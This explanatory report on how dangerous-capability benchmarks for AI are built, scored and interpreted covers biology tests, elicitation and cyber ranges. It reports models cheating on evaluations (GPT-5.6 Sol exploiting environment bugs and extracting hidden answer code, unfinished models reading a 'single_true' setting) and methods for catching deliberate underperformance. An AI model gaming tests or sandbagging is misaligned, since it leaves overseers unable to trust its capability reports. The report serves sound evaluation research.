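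A tester who suspects contamination can use a model whose training data ends before the benchmark's release, as O'Brien and colleagues did with Llama 3.3. The tester can also keep some questions private. If a model scored 80% on the published questions and 60% on private ones of the same difficulty, the most likely explanation would be that the published ones were in its training data. WMDP's 122 rejected questions could serve as the private set, but the team rejected them for being more dangerous, and they may differ from the rest in other ways.

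Many evaluators avoid the problem by publishing no questions. The testing company Gray Swan reports results for 17 benchmarks in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* but keeps the questions private so that they stay out of training data. For tests of dangerous knowledge, secrecy also keeps the questions away from attackers, so designers can write questions closer to the real danger.

Keeping questions secret isn't enough to protect a benchmark. If developers can run the test as often as they like, they can try many versions of a model and keep the one with the best score. This gradually fits the model to the test, even if they never see a question. *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) includes this problem in a list of 57 ways a benchmark can mislead the people who rely on it. The researchers rate its severity at 0.8 out of 1 and estimate that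 restricting access makes it 70% less likely. Both numbers are their own judgements.

The owner also loses some control as soon as testing begins. Most leading models run on their developers' computers, so testing one means sending the questions to its developer. The owner then has to trust the developer not to keep them for training.

### Who can check a private test

The main drawback of secrecy is that outsiders can't examine the questions. O'Brien and colleagues could show that models answer nearly a third of WMDP's biology questions from the options alone because Li and colleagues had published the questions. A private benchmark could have the same flaw for years while its scores looked normal. McGregor and colleagues add that researchers need to see individual questions to compare methods or repeat an experiment. They accept that a benchmark meant to guide decisions may have to give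 up some of that scientific value to last longer.

Li and colleagues also objected that many of the private tests of 2024 covered only a few specific routes to harm, and that secrecy made it harder for outsiders to notice what the tests left out.

Owners of private tests could answer some of these concerns without releasing any questions. They could run the model on the answer options alone and publish the score, or report how often the longest option is correct. They could also let a few vetted specialists inspect the questions and report what they found. Other people still couldn't check the questions for flaws that the owner hadn't thought of.

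Readers have to take much about DualChem, a chemistry benchmark released in October 2026, on trust. Scale AI built it with the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the US government body that began as the AI Safety Institute. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, it has 600 questions on subjects such as molecular design and synthesis. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. The questions are realistic, and their answers could serve either a good or a bad purpose, whereas earlier chemistry benchmarks concentrated on openly harmful requests.

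Scale holds the questions back from developers. Max Fenkell, its head of policy, told FedScoop that models learn widely distributed tests, so governments need tests the models have never seen. Scale makes money building such tests and hopes to build more for the government, but the results on contamination support his argument.

Scale ran DualChem on roughly 30 models. They generally answered about 50% of the questions correctly, and the best reached about 67%. FedScoop doesn't report the answer format, so these figures are hard to interpret. A score of 50% would be twice the guessing rate on a four-option test, but 16 times the guessing rate if each question required models to judge five statements true or false and get all five right. Scale's research lead, Madhu Sehwag, said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice could get from a model, but the reported scores come from models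 answering on their own.

Scale also compared how seriously the models and experts rated each question's potential for misuse. It found "significant" differences, according to FedScoop, which gives no figure and does not make clear whether the models tended to rate questions as more or less serious than the experts did. If they rated them as less serious, a developer could not safely let the model decide which chemistry questions to refuse. The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could have a harmful use. The team found no tendency for them to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, a pattern Sehwag said one would expect.

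## Reading a score: human baselines, error bars and tests that have become too easy

SecureBio reported in December 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on VCT, almost three times the specialists' average. How impressive this is depends on who the specialists were, how long they had and what help they could use. Judging whether the model improved on its predecessor also requires knowing how much a score on a few hundred questions can vary by chance.

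### What "above expert" means

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that the test began as more than 500 questions from 68 virologists about problems in their own laboratories. Contributors needed at least a year of graduate-level research experience and averaged almost six. Other specialists reviewed each question, and SecureBio dropped those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

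To set the baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions from the areas they had named as their strongest. The virologists averaged 22.1%, although SecureBio's later charts show 21.6%. Zhang et al. report that they had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues.

The ban on consulting colleagues matters because virologists often solve such problems by asking each other. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls showing colleagues pictures of cells and gels during a PhD. VCT's correct answers are those that a few virologists agreed on, but its human baseline comes from specialists who each worked alone for at most half an hour. A laboratory team that discussed the problems might score well above 22%. SecureBio suspects that models do well because their training data contains the views of so many specialists. An attacker who has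 no specialist to ask could still gain a lot from a model that outperforms a lone virologist.

SecureBio also reports how many individual experts a model outperforms. When OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% in 2025, it did better than 94% of the virologists on the questions each of them answered. In April 2026 SecureBio found that GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, outperformed all of them. No later model can improve on that ranking, though GPT-5.5 got almost half of the test wrong. Such rankings can also depend on very few answers. On World-Class Biology, a test of rare specialist knowledge, GPT-5.5 outperformed every expert except one, who had answered only two questions.

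Experts' scores differ so much between tests that "expert level" has no fixed meaning. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives expert averages of 79% on ProtocolQA and 38% on BioLP-bench, although both test troubleshooting of laboratory protocols. OpenAI's o3 scored one percentage point below the experts on ProtocolQA, and its o4-mini scored four points below them on BioLP-bench. On WMDP, o1 scored about 87% and experts scored 60%.

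That 27-point lead is less impressive than it looks. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* gives an expert baseline of 60.5% for WMDP's biology questions and uses it as part of a warning threshold. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model shown only the answer options for those questions scored 54.7%, within six points of the experts.

A baseline can also make the threshold for concern too high. AI Frontiers warned in 2025 that some companies' thresholds had begun to exceed virologists' scores. A model as skilled as a virologist would fall below such a threshold, even though a virologist has enough skill to do severe harm.

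### How much a score can vary by chance

SecureBio's results for OpenAI's leading models show a steady rise on VCT:

| Model | Tested or released | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 58% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | about 61% |

The test conditions varied. The GPT-5.6 Sol figure, from SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, is for the model without OpenAI's Codex agent software, and the GPT-6.2 Astra figure leaves out questions the model refused.

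Even under identical conditions, some of the differences could be luck. The 322 questions are a sample of all the virology problems that specialists might have written. With another 322 of the same kind, a model would get a somewhat different score. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score as a fraction and n is the number of questions. For a score of 0.61 on 322 questions, it is 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors (more exactly, 1.96) either side of the score. GPT-6.2 Astra's result is therefore 61% give or take 5.3 points, or roughly 56% to 66%.

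GPT-6 Astra's 58% has a similar margin of error. If the two models had been tested on separate sets of 322 questions, the margin on the difference between them would be 7.6 points, because both scores are uncertain. A 3-point gain would then mean very little. The 17-point rise since o3 is far too large to be due to this kind of chance.

But the two models answered the same questions, and an unusually hard set would have lowered both scores. A paired comparison accounts for this by comparing the models' answers question by question. On VCT, 3 points is about 10 questions. Suppose each model answered every question once and they disagreed on only 20, with the newer model right on 15 and the older one on 5. If neither model were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and 20 tosses would split at least that unevenly only about 4% of the time. Now suppose they disagreed on 100 questions,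 with the newer model right on 55 and the older one on 45. Coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 37% of the time. The same 10-question gain is therefore fairly good evidence of improvement in the first case and almost none in the second.

The two averages can't show which case is closer to the truth, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers who compare models publish the question-by-question differences and their standard errors. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that this paired analysis can be several times more powerful than comparing averages.

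There are other reasons to be cautious about the 3-point gap between the two models. The four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio tested ranged from about 59% to 62% on VCT, so versions of one model differed about as much as the two models did. GPT-6.2 Astra also did worse than earlier models on two of SecureBio's other knowledge tests. SecureBio described the changes as mixed and saw no clear increase in biological capability.

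### Why ten runs are not ten times as many questions

Models usually generate answers with some randomness, so the same model can get a question right on one run and wrong on the next. According to *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing test results, a model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the published gap between two models' scores. SecureBio runs each model on VCT at least ten times and averages the results to reduce this variation.

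More runs give a better estimate of how the model does on these 322 questions. They can't show how it would have done on others. Both kinds of variation appear in a fuller version of the standard error:

SE = √((Q + A/k) / n)

Here Q is the variance in the model's chance of success from question to question, A is the average variance between repeated answers to the same question, k is the number of runs, and n is the number of questions. Only A is divided by k.

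If A is 0.05 for a model that scores 61% on VCT, Q is about 0.188. The 95% margin is then 5.3 points with one run and 4.8 with ten, and no number of runs would bring it below 4.7. To get a much smaller margin, SecureBio would need more questions.

GPT-5.5 scored 52% on VCT, with a margin of error of only 0.3 points. That margin is a reasonable measure of how consistently the model performs on this particular test, but it is far too small to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions, which would add several points. A reader who took it as the uncertainty about the model's skill in virology would be much too confident.

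An analyst can make the same mistake by treating ten runs of 322 questions as 3,220 separate questions. In the example above, this would give a margin of 1.7 points instead of 4.8. *evalci* reports that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the ones people usually publish.

Even a correct margin of error accounts only for chance. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* points out that a test's rankings can be steady from run to run even when the top-scoring models saw its questions in training. VCT's margin likewise doesn't account for any shortcuts in the questions or errors in the answer key.

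### How a question stops being useful

A question that every model answers correctly can't help anyone compare them. Item response theory, which Jin and colleagues used for FUSE, makes it possible to calculate how useful each question is for a model of a given ability. Researchers have applied it to AI for years. For example, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, used it to study programs that played Atari games. A common version gives the chance of a correct answer as

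P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P, θ and b mean the same as in the FUSE formula: the chance of a correct answer, the model's ability and the question's difficulty. The new symbol, a, is the question's discrimination, or how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes the difficulty, and exp(x) is another way of writing e^x. Unlike FUSE's formula, this one makes no allowance for guessing. How much a question tells testers about a model's ability is its information:

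I = a²P(1 − P)

On a question with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a model with ability 0 has an even chance of answering correctly, so the information is 1.5² × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 0.56. A model with ability 3 answers correctly 98.9% of the time, and the information falls to about 0.024. Testers would need 23 such questions to learn as much about the stronger model as they learn about the weaker one from a single question.

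The information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1 divided by the square root of the total. For a test of 100 questions like this one:

| Ability θ | Average score | Information per question | Standard error of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 81.8% | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 95.3% | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 98.9% | 0.024 | 0.64 |

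A model gains almost 32 points on the test when its ability rises from 0 to 1, but less than one point when it rises from 3 to 4. By then the test is saturated, meaning it has become too imprecise to detect the change reliably. Very hard questions are just as uninformative about weak models, which nearly always fail them.

A question's discrimination also affects how much information it gives. When a model has an even chance of answering each question correctly, one question with a discrimination of 1.5 gives as much information as nine with a discrimination of 0.5. A question may discriminate poorly because its wording is confusing, or because weak models can guess the answer from a clue.

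A middling score doesn't guarantee that a test is still informative. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% on VCT could mean that the model has a fair chance of answering most questions correctly, or that it nearly always gets three-fifths of them right and nearly always gets the rest wrong. In the second case, few questions would reveal a small improvement. SecureBio also noticed in its earlier tests that models consistently disagreed with the answer key on a few questions, and the key may be wrong on some of them. If it were wrong on 5% of all questions, a perfect virologist would score only about 95%.

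### Which questions still tell models apart

RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies item response theory to biology tests to learn what benchmark data can reveal about new AI capabilities. It also classifies the tasks to help interpret the statistical results. Many tasks no longer provide useful information, but a group of harder ones still separates the models. Recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks "theorized to be relevant to real-world risks".

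An average can hide gains of this kind. Suppose every leading model correctly answers the same 900 questions on a 1,000-question benchmark. If the last model solved 20 of the other 100 and a new one solves 50, the overall score rises only from 92% to 95%, even though the share of hard questions solved has risen from a fifth to a half.

The word "theorized" matters because the statistics can show that a question is hard and separates strong models from weak ones, but not whether an attacker would need the answer. Judging that requires the threat model.

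If most questions add little, testers can also use far fewer. Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, gave 192 models more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks. These benchmarks mostly test behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests and telling the truth, rather than dangerous skills. Just 75 of the questions gave nearly the same estimates as the full set. Developers could run such a short test many times during training. They would have to keep updating it, though, because the researchers chose the questions that best separate these 192 models, and those questions may all be easy for stronger models.

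The pattern of a model's answers can also reveal that something is wrong with its score. A model that fails easy questions but passes much harder ones may be underperforming deliberately. When Rivera and colleagues told models to do badly on certain categories of question, this check caught 90% of cases, at a threshold that also flagged 10% of honest runs. It worked less well on models that did worse on every kind of question, because they looked like ordinary weaker models. Comparing a model's answers with its past results caught 84% of these cases. A model trained to hide its abilities would probably be harder to catch than one following an instruction to do badly.

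### What a saturated test says about risk

By mid-2025 most public biology tests had become too easy. Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight AI companies' biological risk tests for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. Benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. The three most common benchmarks were VCT, parts of LAB-Bench and parts of WMDP, and only VCT was not yet largely saturated. On most public tests, models had gone from below the expert baseline in early 2023 to clearly above it. Some of the scores and human baselines came from benchmarking that Dev and colleagues published at RAND in 2025. According to Ho and Berg, RAND's analyses together covered more than 30 language models.

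Like Li and colleagues, Ho and Berg consider low scores more informative than high ones. A saturated benchmark can't serve as a rule-out test for any leading model, because they all pass, but passing doesn't prove that a model is dangerous. ProtocolQA, for example, tests whether models can find errors that its designers inserted into published protocols, whereas a real attacker could look up the correct version.

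Risk can also keep growing after a benchmark saturates. Scores level off near 100% because the test has no harder questions, even if the models are still improving. A flat line on WMDP therefore wouldn't show that a new model is no more dangerous than the last.

A stronger argument from sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons is that the tests leave out the main obstacles. No written test measures manual skill, and Ho and Berg found that the companies' tests barely covered access to a well-equipped laboratory. Ho and Berg accept both objections in part, but they point out that virologists don't seem to regard manual skill as much more important than other obstacles, and that many people already have access to suitable laboratories.

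They also argue that anyone who expected a lack of tacit knowledge to hold back amateurs should be less confident once models outperform specialists on VCT. Much of that knowledge is judgement rather than manual skill, and VCT tests some of it. Ho and Berg did not find strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to build bioweapons, but they thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 because the tests could no longer rule out that danger.

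Their review covers the companies' private tests in less detail because the companies published so little about them. Anthropic, for example, measured how much Claude Opus 4 improved people's plans for acquiring a bioweapon, expressed as a multiple of the 25% that people scored with the internet alone. It treated a fivefold improvement as a sign of significant additional risk. That would be a score of 125%, but Anthropic did not explain whether its scale went above 100%. To Ho and Berg's knowledge, four of the eight companies (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had not disclosed whether they ran any biological risk tests.

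Ho and Berg also complained that readers seldom knew how one company's model would do on another company's test. SecureBio has since launched a public dashboard of scores for models from nine companies, all tested with the same settings. It is meant partly to show when a test has saturated, so that evaluators know they need a harder one.

Harder tests are difficult to write when models already outperform the people who would write the answers. Cai (2025) said in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* that going beyond expert performance would require a new set of tools. Instead of using an answer key, evaluators can try the model's answer and see whether it works. Cai reported that SecureBio had already validated, in a real laboratory, some of the protocols that models generated for ABC-Bench.

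## Running the test so that the score shows what the model can do

Even a well-written benchmark gives a low score if the testers use the model badly. CyberSecEval 2, a set of cyber tests from Meta, includes a task to exploit buffer overflows, a common memory error in programs. In the original run, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of them. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that supplies a model with tools and lets it work in steps. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) report in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that the model then exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when given several attempts.

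The 5% was therefore a lower bound, meaning the model could do at least that much and possibly more. The better the elicitation, the closer a score comes to the model's best. OpenAI describes its results for GPT-6 Astra as a lower bound. The UK AI Security Institute said the same of its cyber results for GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

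### What makes a failure reassuring

Developers often treat a model's failure on a set of tasks as evidence that it is safe. *Declare and Justify* (2024), by Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists the assumptions behind this inference, including three for models that already exist.

One assumption is that the testers have thought of every route to harm. If the worry is misuse by people, the testers only have to find the routes an attacker would find. With help from specialists, they might manage that for amateur attackers, but it is much harder to be confident about a state, whose abilities are largely secret. If the worry is an AI system acting on its own, the system may notice routes that no person would.

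Another assumption is that success on the proxy task is necessary for success on the dangerous task. If it isn't, a failure on the proxy isn't reassuring. In the yeast example, a model might be unable to explain why the new flask stayed clear, but someone could skip the diagnosis and repeat the procedure until a culture grew. We could then infer little about that person's chances from the model's failure.

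The last assumption is that the testers got the model's best performance, and Barnett and Thiergart know of no principled way to check this. Their partial answer for misuse is that testers only need to get more out of the model than attackers could. Testers may manage this if they have a version without safety training and can train it further, while the public can use only a monitored product. They lose this advantage if someone steals the model's weights or the developer publishes them.

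This answer fails for a system acting on its own, because the system might use abilities that no tester managed to draw out. Extra training can help testers find a known type of skill, but they can't train a model on examples of an attack that nobody has discovered. Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and justify these assumptions, and to halt development if the justification is inadequate. They think many of the assumptions can't be justified at present, so this rule would be very strict.

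Their argument doesn't make failures worthless. How much a failure tells testers depends on how likely they were to find the skill if the model had it. Let p be the probability, before the test, that the model has the skill, and d the probability that the testers would detect it. If a model without the skill always fails, the probability that a model has the skill despite failing is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

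Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that a model has some skill. If the testers would detect the skill nine times in ten when it is present, a failed test lowers that chance to about 9%. If they would detect it only three times in ten, a failed test lowers the chance only to about 41%, so the experts have learned little. Nobody can measure this detection rate directly, but a rerun like Project Naptime's is good evidence that the rate was low in the original test.

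### Choices that move the score

Before running a benchmark, testers make several choices that affect the result:

| Choice | What usually raises the score |
|---|---|
| Model version | Switching off filters and removing trained refusals |
| Tools | Web search, the ability to run code, and scaffolding that suits the model |
| Number of attempts | Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds |
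| Token budget (how much text the model may produce) and time | More reasoning, longer runs, or several copies working at once |
| Extra training | Practice on similar tasks |

The number of attempts can have a large effect on the score. If a model succeeds on a task with probability p each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A model with a 20% chance of success on one attempt has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Irregular gave GPT-6 Astra ten long cyber tasks, and the model solved nine of them at least once, although its average success rate was 59%.

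Counting a model's best of ten attempts is more reasonable when an attacker can easily recognise a success, so it suits many cyber tasks better than biology questions. Someone breaking into a computer usually knows at once whether an attempt has worked, and can try again if it hasn't, unless the failures alert the defenders. Someone with ten different laboratory protocols from a model might have to carry out each one to find out which was right.

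A model can fail a test because the time limit is too short. When OpenAI's experts asked GPT-6 Astra to break into a browser, they gave it web access, the highest reasoning effort and up to 64 subagents, which are copies of a model that take on parts of the work. It first succeeded after 29 hours, so it would have failed under a one-day limit. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public release. The model needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release.

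Tools make less difference when a task mainly requires knowledge. SecureBio found that GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 68% on World-Class Biology with or without OpenAI's Codex agent software. Web search may still help with such questions, and it seems to have helped in the GPT-6 Astra result that OpenAI later corrected.

Removing refusals doesn't always raise the score either. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra and a "helpful-only" version, which has no trained refusals, on predicting how mutations change a human protein. The ordinary model scored 0.40 and the helpful-only one 0.35. On predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, the ordinary model scored 0.42 and the helpful-only one 0.45. OpenAI reported the higher result on the protein test. Reporting the better of two scores can slightly overstate the model's ability, but that is the safer error in a rule-out test. The choice didn't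 affect the conclusion here, because both versions scored well below OpenAI's provisional thresholds of 0.60 and 0.75.

### Weak elicitation by developers, and what has changed

In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. METR, an independent evaluator, had earlier got 0.51 from the same model on the same part. Anthropic said that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, so differences in the set-up may explain some of the gap. Still, the gap was ten times as large as the difference between Anthropic's own scores for Sonnet 3.6 and the next model, Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.24.

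Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its test of AI research skills, based on single attempts. The score rose to about 0.72 when Google DeepMind recalculated it to allow several attempts.

These models are long out of date, and developers have since improved some of their methods. OpenAI reported GPT-6 Astra's scores for both one attempt and four on a test of reverse engineering software, and it used helpful-only versions in its tests for Critical biological capability. Outside evaluators can also get more help from developers. For its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received a version without refusals, access to the model's unedited reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. SecureBio's policy is to ask developers for versions without filters or safety training, and it promises to tell readers if its access was inadequate.

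Developers have been slower to explain how they ran their tests. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports and found that none gave a well-developed account of the elicitation conditions. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or inadequate elicitation.

### Scoring a model that refuses

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 36 of the other 60 right. Its score is 36% if refusals count as wrong answers and 60% if the testers leave them out.

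The 36% is how often someone would get a correct answer by putting these questions to this version of the model. The 60%, the refusal-corrected score, is how often the model is right when it does answer. A developer needs the first figure to judge how much help its product gives, and should start from the second to estimate what an attacker might get after defeating the refusals.

Even the 60% may differ considerably from the score the model would get if it answered every question. If it could answer only 30% of the refused questions correctly, its full score would be 48%. If it could answer 80% of them, the score would be 68%. The full score is only certain to be between 36% and 76%. OpenAI's method, which counts every refusal as correct, would give 76%. Leaving out the 40 refused questions also increases the margin of error from about 10 points to 12, because the test is smaller.

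For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published scores with refusals counted as wrong and as right on its four tests for High biological capability. The refusal-corrected scores below follow from those by arithmetic:

| Test | OpenAI's threshold | Refusals wrong | Refusals left out | Refusals right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended version | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |
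| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 86.4% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |

The tacit knowledge test is the only one where the scoring method changes whether the model reaches the threshold. It has 60 questions, and the scores correspond to 38 right answers, 6 wrong ones and 16 refusals. The model would have needed to get 10 of the 16 refused questions right to reach the threshold. If it had been as accurate on those as on the 44 it attempted, it would have got about 14 right. OpenAI therefore had good reason to treat the model as above the threshold, even though its unadjusted score was almost 17 points below it.

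Counting refusals as correct is a cautious way to decide whether a model might have crossed a threshold, but a poor way to track progress, because a model that refused every question would score 100%. OpenAI noticed a milder form of this problem with GPT-6 Astra, which refused more often than earlier models on some of the tests. Some of its scores rose sharply, and OpenAI attributed this mostly to safety training rather than greater ability.

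### SecureBio's variants of GPT-6.2 Astra

SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra with different combinations of safeguards, including a "railfree" (helpful-only) variant. SecureBio excluded refusals from its scores on the knowledge benchmarks because it wanted to measure how well the model answered, not how much help the product would give.

On the benchmark about evading DNA-order screening, the variants gave very different results:

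| Variant | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Filters off, early version | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | 100% |
| Railfree | 0% |
| Full safeguards (three configurations) | 100% |

The 2.1% was a surprise because OpenAI's earlier pre-release models had refused every request on this benchmark even without filters. A tester with access only to the fully protected configurations would have missed the problem, since the filters blocked every request throughout the assessment. The product looked just as safe, although anyone who got past the filters would have met almost no resistance from the model's trained refusals.

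A refusal rate can also hide differences in what the model does when it doesn't refuse. The early version sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping. That is safer than doing exactly what the user asked, but SecureBio warned that the user might be able to apply the same help to a dangerous sequence.

Correcting for refusals can't measure the updated version's skill at this task, because it refused everything and left no answers to score. SecureBio had to test the railfree variant instead, which scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of GPT-6 Astra's railfree variant. A high refusal rate is a problem even when it is below 100%. SecureBio corrected an earlier pre-release model's results on a protein-design test for refusals, but there were too many refusals for much further analysis.

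### Scoring a model that cheats

Testers face a similar choice about how to score a model that cheats. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffolding. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

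METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The lowest figure counts only what the model achieved within the rules. It may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The highest figure includes credit for skills the model never used. Finding a hole in a test environment takes skill, which may be worrying in a cyber test, but it isn't the skill the task was meant to measure. Leaving out the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs from less than two days of work to more than a year.

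METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. It instead based its conclusion that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR also thinks that the prompts and wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so another evaluator might have found a different rate.

A better solution is to close the loopholes and run the test again, but testers have to find them first. OpenAI used to give models sets of five designed proteins and ask which would bind to a target. Exactly one in each set did, though the instructions didn't reveal this. When OpenAI read the records of the models' work, it found that some unfinished versions of its new models had worked out that there was only one correct answer from a setting in the test environment whose name included "single_true".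 This was partly why it retired the test. GPT-6 Astra itself scored 0%, so OpenAI couldn't have spotted the problem from its score.

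## Testing cyberattack skills in simulated networks

Cyber testers can let a model attack computers they own, so they don't need to substitute a harmless task. They have to decide how much of a real organisation's network to build, and they usually leave out the people who would defend it.

### From puzzles to whole networks

The simplest hands-on test is a capture-the-flag challenge, a puzzle from hacking competitions. The model gets a deliberately flawed system and must find a hidden piece of data, the flag. By April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. No model could complete any of these challenges before April 2025.

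These puzzles test skills in isolation. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) also criticised them for being too simple and for poorly representing the monitoring that real defenders use.

Other tests use flaws in real software. ExploitBench contains 20 serious flaws, and Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra also found and used two previously unknown ones. But a model that can break into one program may still fail to navigate an organisation's network.

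AISI describes its cyber ranges as simulated networks in which the model must link many steps, starting from a first point of access.

| Test | What the model has to do | What the test usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag puzzle | Exploit a planted flaw | Linking steps together, and defenders |
| Test on real software | Turn a flaw into a working attack | The surrounding network, and defenders |
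| Range without defences | Link many steps across a network | Defenders, alarms and any cost of being caught |
| Hardened range | Find a way through a well-protected network | People who respond to alarms, real users and old, forgotten equipment |

### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company. The goal is to steal sensitive data from a protected database, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps form nine milestones, so a model can earn credit for partial progress. AISI also reports the average number of steps completed. It allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

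In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, so its seven unsuccessful attempts averaged about 18. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, which is half the steps. An attack that stops halfway would do less than half the harm of a complete one, because the data is at the end of the chain.

The Decoder reported in May that a later version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. The earlier version had finished it in 3 of 10. This is weak evidence of improvement by itself, because two equally good versions would split nine successes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time. The results are more convincing on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The earlier version got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so its attempts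 didn't test its skill with industrial equipment. The later version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, the same as the earlier Mythos Preview.

A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the completion rate for a long chain. Suppose all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt. A model that succeeded at each step 96.3% of the time would finish 30% of attempts, and one that succeeded 98.4% of the time would finish 60%. In real attempts, a single failure matters less because a model can often try the step again.

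Each range also tests models on only one network, so extra attempts can't show how a model would do on a different one.

### Zero Energy

AISI warned in April that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It spent five months building a harder one, Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, and the goal is to gain administrative control of the research computers. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately planted route to the goal. The testers told the models the goal but gave no hints. Engadget reported that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed.

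AISI published the results on 1 December 2026. The times and costs below come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), and the run counts come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
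| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

A model with a 78% chance of success on each attempt would succeed twelve times in a row about 5% of the time, so twelve successes out of twelve don't prove that a model never fails. But the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be due to luck. AISI also saw the two newer models form hypotheses, design experiments and build their own tools, which no model had done in its earlier ranges.

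A router error in the range helped the models by giving them more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. The results therefore show what the models can do once they are partly inside a network, but provide little evidence about whether they could get in. AISI plans to test both starting positions in the next version.

### What the results mean for defended networks

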